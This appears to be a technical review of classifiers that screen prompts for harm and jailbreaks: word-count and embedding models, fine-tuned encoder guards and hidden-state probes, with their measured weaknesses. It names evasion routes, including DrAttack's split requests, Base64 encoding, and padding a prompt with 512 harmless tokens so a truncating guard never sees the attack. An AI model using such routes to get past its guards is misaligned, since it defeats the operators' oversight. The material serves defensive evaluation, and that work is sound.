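| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Mean delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting (boosted trees) | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms | 464 ms |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms | 285 ms |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 93.0% | 194 ms | 423 ms |
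| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms | 326 ms |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 94.3% | 94.0% | 86 ms | 541 ms |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 92.8% | 117 ms | 355 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms | 492 ms |

The best classifier caught only about 30 more of the 2,568 harmful prompts than logistic regression did.

When Ahmed and colleagues timed the components separately, the embedding took 35.27 milliseconds and LightGBM took 2.32, for a total of 37.59. The embedding accounts for 94% of the time, so a faster classifier could save at most about two milliseconds. The paper's summary pairs the 37.59-millisecond total with a recall of 95.9%, but HistGradientBoosting achieved that recall, and its component total was 44.67 milliseconds.

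The component times also leave out data conversion, scheduling and other overheads. With these included, logistic regression had a median delay of 41 milliseconds. A few slow requests raised the mean to 53, and the 99th percentile was 326. The team timed only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two, and a reliable estimate would need thousands. Even the means are uncertain, because a second table gives 65 milliseconds for LightGBM and 53 for HistGradientBoosting, which reverses their order.

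More seriously, the reported accuracy figures can't all be true of the same classifier on the same prompts. A precision of 95.2% at 95.9% recall implies about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts, or 6%. But Ahmed and colleagues also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, which would mean no false alarms at a threshold of 0.25. They also call the test "in-distribution", although they say its harmful prompts came from sources absent from training.

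With a recall of 95.9%, the classifier missed about 105 prompts in total. Even if all of those were Bengali, it caught about 87% of the 800 Bengali prompts, although BGE-small is an English embedding model. It may have done so by flagging almost anything in Bengali. The test couldn't detect this if the harmless prompts were all in English, as AlpacaEval's are.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested HistGradientBoosting on three kinds of disguised attack. It caught all 60 prompts with a nonsense suffix of the type that automated attacks generate. It caught all 100 Base64 prompts when a preprocessing step decoded them first, but only 7% without that step. Anyone who copies this step needs a stricter test for Base64 than the paper's formula, which accepts any four consecutive letters or digits and would therefore match most English words.

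The third attack, DrAttack, splits a harmful request into parts and hides them in a harmless-looking template. The classifier caught none of the 60 examples. According to the paper, lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all of them without false alarms. But the paper also reports that most of them scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below that threshold. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is safer to assume that this classifier misses DrAttack.

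### Brittleness on new sources

Builders often pool several datasets, set aside a random part for testing and train on the rest, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) explains why this inflates a classifier's test score. Many datasets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies such a dataset also predicts the label. For example, a classifier can score well by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless.

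Fomin recommends leaving out one whole dataset, training on the others, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. When he tested logistic regression on hidden states this way, AUROC was 8 to 16.5 points lower than under ordinary cross-validation. He also suggests training a second classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from. If it succeeds easily, the main classifier could be using the same clues. Reflex-Guard's training data is an extreme case, with one source for each label.

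*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested both shallow recipes on unfamiliar sources. The experiment used 694 training prompts from three datasets and logistic regression in both cases, first on TF-IDF values and then on frozen BGE-small embeddings. One test set came from the same sources as the training data. The other three came from new sources:

- HarmBench and Alpaca: harmful requests and ordinary instructions.
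- Qualifire: a large set of prompt injections and harmless prompts.
- r1char9 and NotInject: prompt injections, and harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

The table gives averages over three random splits of the training sources, with recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Test prompts | TF-IDF: AUROC | TF-IDF: recall | Embedding: AUROC | Embedding: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
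| Same sources as training | 0.90 | 62% | 0.93 | 71% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.67 | 28% | 0.83 | 41% |
| Qualifire | 0.74 | 15% | 0.80 | 24% |
| r1char9 and NotInject | 0.92 | 54% | 0.65 | 10% |

The embedding did better than TF-IDF on the first two new sources, though its recall still fell sharply. It did much worse than TF-IDF on the last, which the paper attributes to telltale wording in that dataset's attacks. A builder would have chosen TF-IDF after testing only on r1char9 and NotInject, but embeddings after testing only on Qualifire.

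The recall figures are also optimistic because each test set had its own threshold, chosen using that set's harmless prompts. An operator who kept the old threshold on new traffic could see both recall and the false-positive rate change. The small training set may explain part of the fall, but Shire and Kim trained on almost 40 times as many prompts and still found large errors on unfamiliar text.

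The classifiers' errors were mostly false alarms. In a test on 250 harmless texts from each of four specialist fields, the TF-IDF classifier flagged none of the medical texts, 0.4% of the computer code and 1.2% of the financial texts, but 25% of the legal texts, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Recall on attacks in the vocabulary of these fields was between 92% and 99.6%, so an operator who checked only recall would have missed the problem.

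Hand-written rules don't reliably improve a word-based classifier. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* added indicators for phrases that override instructions, mention the system prompt or assign the model a new role. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 on HarmBench and Alpaca but fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on r1char9 and NotInject.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of paraphrase or translation, but the TF-IDF formula shows how each affects word counts. Words that never occurred in training have no entry in the vector, so a prompt in a language absent from training produces a vector of zeros unless it shares names or numbers with the training data. When the vector is all zeros, z equals b, and every such prompt gets the same score, whether it is harmless or harmful. A paraphrase has a milder effect, because each unseen synonym removes one familiar word from the sum. Embeddings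 should tolerate English paraphrases better, but there is little reason to trust an English embedding model's scores in other languages.

### Where the design still makes sense, and what to monitor

A shallow classifier suits a service whose traffic is narrow and predictable. If nearly all users ask an insurer's chatbot about claims, the builder can collect harmless prompts from that chatbot, and the classifier doesn't need to recognize every kind of innocent text. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) used simple classifiers to detect jailbreaks of a clinical training system. A random forest did best on the held-out prompts, and logistic regression was competitive in cross-validation. The paper tested only this domain, so its results support using shallow classifiers in narrow services but not in a general-purpose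 gateway.

The word-count recipe also suits an operator without a GPU or similar accelerator. Scoring a prompt takes one multiplication for each distinct term in it, which any processor can do quickly. An embedding model needs billions of operations even for a short prompt. The Reflex-Guard table reports delays measured on a GPU, so an operator who plans to run the embedding on an ordinary processor has to measure the delay on that processor.

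Classifiers built either way are easy to retrain often. Logistic regression on a 384-number embedding has only 385 values to fit, and the builder can store the embeddings of old prompts and compute only those of new ones. This makes it practical to retrain daily on newly missed attacks. The new examples should come from real traffic where possible. When Shire and Kim added 419 specially written harmless prompts to the training data of their two encoder guards, false alarms almost disappeared on similar prompts but fell only slightly or not at all on prompts from public datasets.

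If the operator has an accelerator and can accept a longer training run, fine-tuning a small encoder may be worth the effort. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT, a small transformer, was clearly better at recognizing known jailbreaks than simple classifiers trained on separately extracted features.

All of these classifiers are brittle, so the operator has to monitor them while they are in use. The share of prompts flagged each day, broken down by language, length and part of the service, can reveal a change in traffic. With word counts, the share of words missing from the vocabulary gives an early warning. With embeddings, the operator should also watch for prompts longer than the embedding model's input limit, because the software may cut off the end before the embedding is computed.

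These signals don't reveal missed attacks, so people also have to label samples of the traffic. Reviewing only flagged prompts measures precision but not recall. In the earlier example, the gateway passed 936 prompts, five of them harmful. A random sample of 200 passed prompts would contain about one harmful prompt, so the operator also needs a fixed set of known attacks, with paraphrases and translations, to run after every retraining. At least one source in that set should never enter the training data.

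An embedding classifier's weights are valid only for the embedding model that produced its training vectors. The operator should therefore keep using the same version of that model, and retrain the classifier and reset its threshold whenever the version changes.

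## Fine-tuning a small encoder

Training an embedding classifier updates only the simple model on top and leaves the embedding model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning an encoder guard updates both parts together, so the transformer itself learns to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently.

### From tokens to a probability

The tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of the prompt's own tokens. Each token starts as a vector of a few hundred numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, taking account of their positions. For token i it computes

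aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where q, k and v are three vectors that the layer derives from each token's current vector, and d is the length of k. The weight aᵢⱼ sets how much token j contributes to the new vector for token i, and the weights for each token add up to 1.

In an encoder, each token can attend to tokens both before and after it, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. In a language model that writes text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Is it a crime to poison my neighbour's dog, and how do I report it?", an encoder's vector for "poison" can therefore draw on "crime" before it and "report" after it, which is context that word counts leave out.

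After the last layer, the guard keeps only the classification token's vector, h, as a summary of the prompt. A linear layer computes one score for each class, and the softmax function turns the two scores into a probability of harm:

z₀ = w₀ · h + b₀ (harmless)

z₁ = w₁ · h + b₁ (harmful)

p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

If z₀ is −0.5 and z₁ is 1.7, p is 0.90. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that reducing a prompt to one summary vector loses useful information from the other tokens and the middle layers.

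A fine-tuned encoder needs only one pass to classify a prompt because it doesn't generate text. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed their smallest encoder at 19 milliseconds per prompt on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. WildGuard, a generative guard with 7 billion parameters, took 744 milliseconds. But YuFeng-XGuard, which is also generative and has 8 billion parameters, took only 51, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. The number of tokens each guard writes probably matters more. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a 395-million-parameter encoder was as accurate as a 1.24-billion-parameter guard that reasons before giving its verdict, although the reasoning multiplied the computation needed for inference by about 100.

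### Training the encoder

Guard builders usually download an encoder pretrained on general text, such as BERT or Microsoft's DeBERTa. BERT's developers pretrained it by selecting about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text, masking most of them, and training the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The guard builder adds a new linear layer and trains the whole model on labelled prompts. The usual loss for each prompt is −ln of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

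*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) fine-tunes BERT with two passes through the training data, using a learning rate of 0.000002 for the encoder and 0.0001 for the new layer. The smaller rate limits how far training moves the pretrained weights. At a threshold of 0.48, the resulting guard caught 86% of harmful test prompts with a precision of 93.5%. At 0.13 it caught all of them, but precision fell to 62.9%. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply false-positive rates of 6% and 59%.

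### Prompts longer than the input limit

Most released encoder guards accept only 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 English words. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists 14 prompt-injection detectors, of which ten have a limit of 512 tokens, one of 1,024 and three of 2,048. Some encoders can't accept more than 512 tokens because they have position vectors for only that many. Longer inputs also take more compute because every token attends to every other, so an input four times as long has sixteen times as many pairs of tokens to process.

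The simplest way to handle a prompt longer than the limit is to truncate it. The sample code in leolee99's *PIGuard*, the download page for one of these guards, does this. An attacker who knows about the truncation can put 512 tokens of harmless text before the attack, which then reaches the target model without being checked by the guard.

The alternative is to split the prompt into windows, score each one and use the highest score. Overlapping windows reduce the risk that a boundary will cut an attack in two. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a classifier for evasive answers, uses windows of L = 512 tokens that start S = 256 tokens apart. A text of T tokens then needs

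M = ⌈max(T − L, 0) / S⌉ + 1

windows, or seven for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The operator can run them in parallel, but pays for seven passes.

Each additional window also adds a chance of a false alarm. If each window independently had a 1% chance of triggering one, the gateway would flag 6.8% of harmless 2,000-token prompts. Windows from the same prompt aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but a threshold chosen on short prompts may still flag too many long ones. The operator should measure the false-positive rate separately for each range of lengths.

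Splitting a prompt into chunks can also miss a request whose parts look harmless on their own. *LongGuard* (2026) cites attacks that spread harmful instructions across a long prompt. Splitting was still one of two remedies that restored detection on long inputs in that study, because a harmful passage makes up a larger share of a short chunk than of the full prompt.

### Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and GLiNER Guard

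Released encoder guards differ more in what they detect than in how they work.

| Model | Parameters | Starting model | Trained to detect | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | Attempts to override instructions | 512 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 86M | mDeBERTa-base | The same, with non-English training data | 512 |
| PIGuard | about 184M | DeBERTaV3-base | Prompt injection | 512 |
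| GLiNER Guard, compact versions | 145M and 147M | mmBERT-small | Harmful content, attacks, personal data | 384 in training |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209M | GLiNER2 Multi | The same | 384 in training |

The parameter counts aren't all comparable because Meta counts only the main layers of its models, not the vocabulary table. PIGuard therefore doesn't take twice as much computation to run as the 86M model. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured the same number of operations, about 60 billion, for PIGuard and the first version of Prompt Guard, which has as many main-layer parameters as the 86M model.

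Meta's model card for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful, so "How do I build a pipe bomb?" does not qualify. When Minko and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, its F1 was 16.4%, compared with 97.7% to 99.7% for their own models. An operator who wants to block dangerous requests therefore needs a second classifier, though this result doesn't show that Prompt Guard 2 is poor at detecting attempts to override instructions.

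On Meta's own test of jailbreak detection, the 86M model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, although its AUROC was already 0.987, compared with 0.998 for the new model. Meta attributes the gain to a new penalty in the training loss for extreme confidence on harmless training prompts, which is meant to keep the model from overfitting to them. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check the result.

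The 22M model caught 88.7% on the same test. It took 19.3 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100, compared with 92.4 for the larger model. Its AUROC on multilingual data was lower, at 0.942 compared with 0.995, because its starting model has no multilingual version. In its developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta suggests the 22M model for English-only services with limited hardware.

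PIGuard addresses the false alarms that single words can trigger. Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one to three attack words such as "ignore". The first Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of them, and ProtectAI v2, another encoder guard, let through 57%. When ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged a question about ignoring a warning in some code, its attention was concentrated on the word "ignore".

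To correct this, Li and Liu first trained a guard on about 77,000 prompts, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and trained a new guard from scratch. The new guard correctly passed 87.3% of NotInject prompts, up from 64.3%, and detected 77.4% of attacks, up from 76.0%. A standard technique against such shortcuts achieved 86.7% on NotInject but reduced attack detection to 65.5%.

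Li, Liu and colleagues renamed the guard because of licensing issues and published the work as *PIGuard* (2025). NotInject is a favourable test for this method because the same language model wrote both the test prompts and the corrective training prompts. The guard still flagged 14% of harmless prompts from two other benchmarks, far more than the 0.3% that Waibl and colleagues measured, so neither figure predicts the rate on a particular service.

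GLiNER Guard is broader in scope, classifying harmful content and attacks and also finding personal data such as names and addresses. The 147M version processes the category names together with the prompt. The 145M version encodes the category names separately, so the operator can store and reuse their vectors.

On prompts from Aegis 2.0, an English safety benchmark, the three versions had F1 scores of about 80%, close to WildGuard's 81.5% but below YuFeng-XGuard's 86.4%. The three versions had an advantage on this test because their training data included the training part of Aegis 2.0. On the multilingual prompts of PolyGuard, they scored 66% to 72%, while YuFeng-XGuard scored 86%. Minko and colleagues report F1 but not false-positive rates, so an operator cannot tell how many harmless prompts the guards would block.

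Adding a new category just by typing its name is unlikely to work well with the compact versions. In a test by Minko and colleagues, these versions picked the right one of 77 kinds of request in a banking dataset 1% and 8% of the time, while random guessing would achieve 1.3%. Omni reached 59%, compared with 70% for its starting model before any safety training.

The 147M version can process 194 requests per second on one A100, but at that load the median request takes 480 milliseconds, compared with 20 for a prompt processed alone. *GLiGuard* (2026), a separate model with a similar name, also scores prompts against categories supplied as input. In its own comparison, it came within 1.7 F1 points of the best generative guard on prompts, although the other guards were 23 to 90 times larger.

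### COGNIT-Guard inside its own domain

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned an encoder on Chinese questions about law and corporate compliance. Many are dual-use. For example, a user may ask whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under Article 105 of the Criminal Law. The question is legitimate but contains many alarming terms.

Chen collected 3,551 unique prompts, including legal questions, compliance questions and disguised attacks. Two annotators labelled each prompt independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The main test set has 607 prompts that were not in the training data, 238 harmless and 369 harmful. Chen compared three classifiers on it: boosted trees (XGBoost) on TF-IDF values, the 322-million-parameter encoder Laya before any fine-tuning on this domain, and Laya after fine-tuning.

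| | TF-IDF and XGBoost | Untuned encoder | Tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.39% | 76.61% | 98.85% |
| False-positive rate | 5.88% | 35.71% | 0.42% |
| Recall | 96.21% | 84.55% | 98.37% |
| Expected calibration error | 13.11% | 5.38% | 1.12% |
| Brier score | 0.0525 | 0.1654 | 0.0104 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the true label, 0 or 1, so lower is better.

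The untuned encoder did much worse than word counts, even though it uses word order. It flagged 85 of the 238 harmless prompts. Chen found that its scores stayed high when a prompt contained sensitive terms, even if the surrounding words made clear that the user was asking about the law. After fine-tuning, the encoder flagged one harmless prompt. With only 238 to test on, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.07% to 2.34%.

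The word-count classifier was right far more often than the untuned encoder, but its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Its confidence must have been too low on most prompts. It was wrong on only 4.6% of all prompts, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.6 points of its 13.1% calibration error. An operator who used its scores to decide which prompts need a closer check would check too many. Fine-tuning improved both the encoder's accuracy and its calibration. The tuned encoder took about 22 milliseconds per prompt on a Huawei accelerator.

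Chen, the sole author, built the test set, which covers a single domain. The training and test prompts come from the same collection, and Chen removed only exact duplicates, so reworded versions of training prompts may remain in the test set. The word-count classifier's 95% accuracy also suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to predict most of the labels. A compliance service with different users should expect a score below 98.85%.

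### The same encoder on general safety questions

Chen also tested the classifiers on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a Chinese benchmark, after converting them into prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The sample has 300 questions from each of seven categories, such as offensiveness, mental health and illegal activities. Since 1,406 of the prompts are safe, a classifier that always answered "safe" would be 67% accurate, which is higher than any classifier in the table. Recall is calculated from Chen's counts of correct answers and false alarms.

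| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 66.95% | 0% | 0% |
| TF-IDF and XGBoost | 53.29% | 37.98% | 35.6% |
| Untuned encoder | 60.33% | 24.68% | 30.0% |
| Encoder tuned on compliance data | 56.81% | 27.03% | 24.1% |
| Encoder tuned on compliance and general data | 65.05% | 19.84% | 34.4% |

Fine-tuning on compliance prompts lowered the encoder's accuracy by 3.5 points. The tuned encoder flagged 24% of the unsafe questions and 27% of the safe ones, so it did no better than random flagging. Accuracy fell most on offensiveness, from 55% to 47%, but rose from 59% to 65% on illegal activities, a subject closer to the training data.

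Chen then repeated the fine-tuning with 458 general safety examples mixed into the compliance data. Accuracy on the general questions rose to 65.05%, with better recall and fewer false positives than before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on the 607 compliance prompts also rose, to 99.67%, and the false-positive rate on them stayed at 0.42%.

Chen concludes that the mixture eliminates the loss from specialization. It does compared with the untuned encoder, but the guard still misses two-thirds of the unsafe questions and flags a fifth of the safe ones, so an operator could not use it as a general-purpose gateway. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the format. Chen made sure that the 458 examples didn't overlap with the 2,100 test questions, but the encoder would still learn what the benchmark's questions look like from examples in the same benchmark.

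A second model in the study only partly fits the pattern. CLM-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and encodes the prompt and the safety criteria separately, scored 36% on the general questions before tuning. Tuning on compliance data alone raised its score to 55%, so it did not show the first model's loss from specialization. Adding general examples raised the score further, to 64%.

The low scores may also be partly due to the conversion. A multiple-choice question about whether a remark is offensive is not much like a request someone would send to a chatbot, and a guard that does badly on such questions could still be adequate at screening requests. Comparing the versions of the encoder is more informative than looking at any single score, because all the versions were tested on the same questions.

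### Testing after each fine-tune

Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on an application's own prompts to improve accuracy and reduce false positives. Chen's results inside the compliance domain support that advice, but the specialized encoder was useless on general questions. Testing only on compliance prompts would not have revealed this.

After every fine-tune, the builder should run two fixed test sets, one from the service's domain and one from outside it. The outside set should include harmful subjects that are rare in the domain, ordinary harmless requests, and every language users write in. The builder should record recall and the false-positive rate for each set at the threshold the gateway will use.

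The training mix should keep some general data, both harmful and harmless. Chen's figure of 458 examples comes from one experiment, so several amounts are worth trying. The general examples should come from different sources than the outside test set.

Retraining from the pretrained encoder also seems better than continuing to train the current guard. When Li and Liu continued training their existing guard with the 1,000 corrective prompts, it passed 68% of NotInject. A new guard trained on the old and new data together passed 87%. Retraining takes longer, but an encoder this small can be retrained in full whenever the data changes.

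## Reading a language model's hidden states

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors that a language model computes while processing a prompt. Unlike fine-tuning, training the probe does not change the model's weights. The model is usually the target itself, so the probe adds very little computation, but the target has to process the prompt before the probe can classify it.

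### Training a probe

A hidden state is the vector that represents one token after one of the model's layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token prompt produces 16,000 hidden states. Because no token can attend to later ones, only the last token's hidden state in each layer can depend on the whole prompt.

Simple classifiers work on these vectors because different kinds of text tend to produce clearly separated hidden states. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 models and collected the last token's hidden state at every layer. In the later layers, a linear classifier could separate most pairs of fields perfectly. In safety-trained models, harmless, harmful and adversarial prompts also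 formed separable groups.

To train a probe, the builder runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the hidden states, chooses one or more layers, combines the tokens' vectors and fits a classifier.

The prompts need cleaning first, because hidden states also encode details unrelated to harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier given only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before collecting hidden states.

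Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes on validation prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and validated them on 50 of each. The best layer for the last token of a chat-formatted prompt was the 12th of 24 in one small Qwen model and the 18th of 24 in another. Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the hidden states from all layers into one vector. Their probe, which also covers the target model's answer, let through about 1.4% of jailbreaks in a fixed test set, and versions with fewer layers let through more.

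The format of the prompt also affects how well a probe works. Chat models expect special markers around the user's text, and the last token after those markers seems to be particularly informative. On four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer's last-token probes caught 91% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate with the markers and 69% without them. A third method, which takes the largest value across all tokens for each position in the vector, caught 81% without the markers. Training data should be in exactly the format that the service uses.

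Logistic regression is often enough for the classifier. An even simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, and scores a new prompt by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. On average across 12 small models, this method had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A direction that Llorente-Saguer optimized for ranking had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80%.

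Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that a probe works. If a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the builder has 200 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes, even if the labels are random. To avoid this problem, Saglam and colleagues excluded two scientific fields that had fewer abstracts than some models' hidden states had dimensions. A penalty on large weights helps, but the builder still has to test the probe on held-out prompts to find out whether it has learned anything useful.

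A probe that merely detects that the target is about to refuse would miss the same jailbreaks as the target's own safety training. Llorente-Saguer tested for this on "abliterated" models, whose weights other developers had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. The probes' AUROC on these models differed from that on the original chat models by at most 0.003, so the signal can remain after the tendency to refuse is removed. But all the prompts were single messages in clean English, without adversarial suffixes or multi-turn escalation, so the result doesn't show that the signal also survives such attacks.

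### Averaging, attention and rolling windows

A probe that reads only the last token's hidden state relies on one vector to summarize the entire prompt. Other probes use every token's hidden state and combine the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In the formulas below, xⱼ is the hidden state of token j at the chosen layer and n is the number of tokens. Each probe computes a score f, which is converted to a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f + b))).

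The mean linear probe scores every token with the same weights, w, and averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

The attention probe lets some tokens count more than others. It first passes each xⱼ through a small neural network to get a vector yⱼ, then computes

f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

The vector v determines each token's score and q determines its weight. Training fits both. A probe can have several such "heads", each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs.

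The maximum of rolling means averages over only m neighbouring tokens at a time. It slides this window along the prompt and keeps the highest average:

f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − m + 1 to t

Here aⱼ is exp(q · yⱼ), as in the attention probe. A simpler version gives all tokens in the window equal weight. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and ten heads.

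Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 40 tokens, each with a score of 3, and every other token has a score of −1. The attention probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, and b is zero. The table shows the results for the same passage in a short prompt and a long one.

| Probe | f, 50 tokens | p | f, 4,000 tokens | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 2.20 | 0.90 | −0.96 | 0.28 |
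| Attention | 2.95 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The mean linear probe gives the long prompt a score of (40 × 3 − 3,960) / 4,000, or −0.96. Its score turns negative once the prompt is longer than 160 tokens. The attention probe's score turns negative only past 2,440 tokens, but in the long prompt the 3,960 harmless tokens still outweigh the 40 harmful ones, even though each counts for only a twentieth as much. The rolling probe gives the same score at any length because at least one window lies entirely inside the harmful passage.

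The maximum has the opposite weakness. Adding text to the end of a prompt can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the highest window score can only rise or stay the same. A prompt of a million tokens has almost a million windows, and a high score on one harmless window is enough to flag the whole prompt. Encoder guards that split a prompt into windows have the same problem on a smaller scale.

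A probe that scores individual tokens also needs a way to learn from labels that apply to whole texts. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weighting the loss at each position by

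uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so a harmful text's innocent opening costs it almost nothing. A confident false alarm in a harmless text gets a large weight and a large penalty. Probes trained with both the averaging and the weighting let through fewer jailbreaks than probes trained with either one alone.

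### The cost of a probe

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the cost of a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The probe multiplies every number in a token's hidden states by a weight and adds up the products, which takes about two operations per number. With L layers and hidden states of d numbers, the cost per token is

2 × L × d = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A pass through a separate model with N parameters takes roughly 2N operations per token, so an external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues give Gemma 3 27B 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but even if both figures were twice as large, the probe would need less than one five-thousandth of the external classifier's operations.

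For a 500-token prompt, the linear probe takes about 190 million operations and the external classifier 4 trillion. A probe that reads a single vector can be more complex and still take fewer operations. Khatri and colleagues trained a six-layer neural network on Llama 3.1 8B that classifies only the last token's final hidden state. The layer sizes in the paper add up to 13.9 million weights (its figure of 12.6 million matches the first two layers alone), so the probe takes about 28 million operations for a prompt of any length. It ran in under a millisecond.

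These figures exclude the pass through the language model, because the target would have made that pass anyway. This is fair for prompts that the gateway lets through. For a blocked prompt, the operator has paid for a prefill that produced nothing except the probe's input. With a probe on the target, the earlier formula for the cost per request, c + (1 − b), becomes

c + 1 − b(1 − r)

where c is again the screening cost, b the share of prompts blocked, and r the share of the target's cost that goes into prefill. If the gateway blocks 6.4% of prompts and prefill makes up a fifth of the cost, blocking saves 5.1% instead of 6.4%. Since c is close to zero, the probe still pays for itself more easily than a separate model.

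### Dependence on the target

A probe on the target model cannot screen a prompt before the target reads it, because the target has to run at least as far as the layer the probe uses. For a last-token probe, the target has to process the entire prompt. If the probe uses a middle layer, the serving software could in principle stop there and skip the remaining layers. The probe still offers most of the practical benefits of a serial check. Its verdict can be ready before the target starts decoding, and so before any text reaches the user or any agent calls a tool, and the added delay is negligible.

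The operator also needs access to the hidden states, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Even an operator who hosts an open model needs serving software that exposes them during prefill, and has to maintain the probe's connection to that software when it changes.

Each new target model needs its own probe. Two unrelated models may have hidden states of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same position in the vector doesn't mean the same thing in both models. If the models are closely related, as after a routine update, an operator might hope to keep the old probe. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and applied the probes to the chat models built from those base models. The table compares these transferred probes with probes fitted directly on the chat models. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive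 rate.

| Model family | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, own probe | Recall, transferred | Recall, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

The old probe remained usable in three families, but in Gemma-3 it missed more than four-fifths of harmful prompts, although its AUROC still looked respectable. Llorente-Saguer found that training had rotated the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts by 73 degrees in Gemma-3, compared with 17 to 39 degrees in the other families. An operator could not have predicted this from the models, and so needs to retest the probe after every update to the target model and probably refit it. Llorente-Saguer needed only 100 examples of each class, so refitting takes little work.

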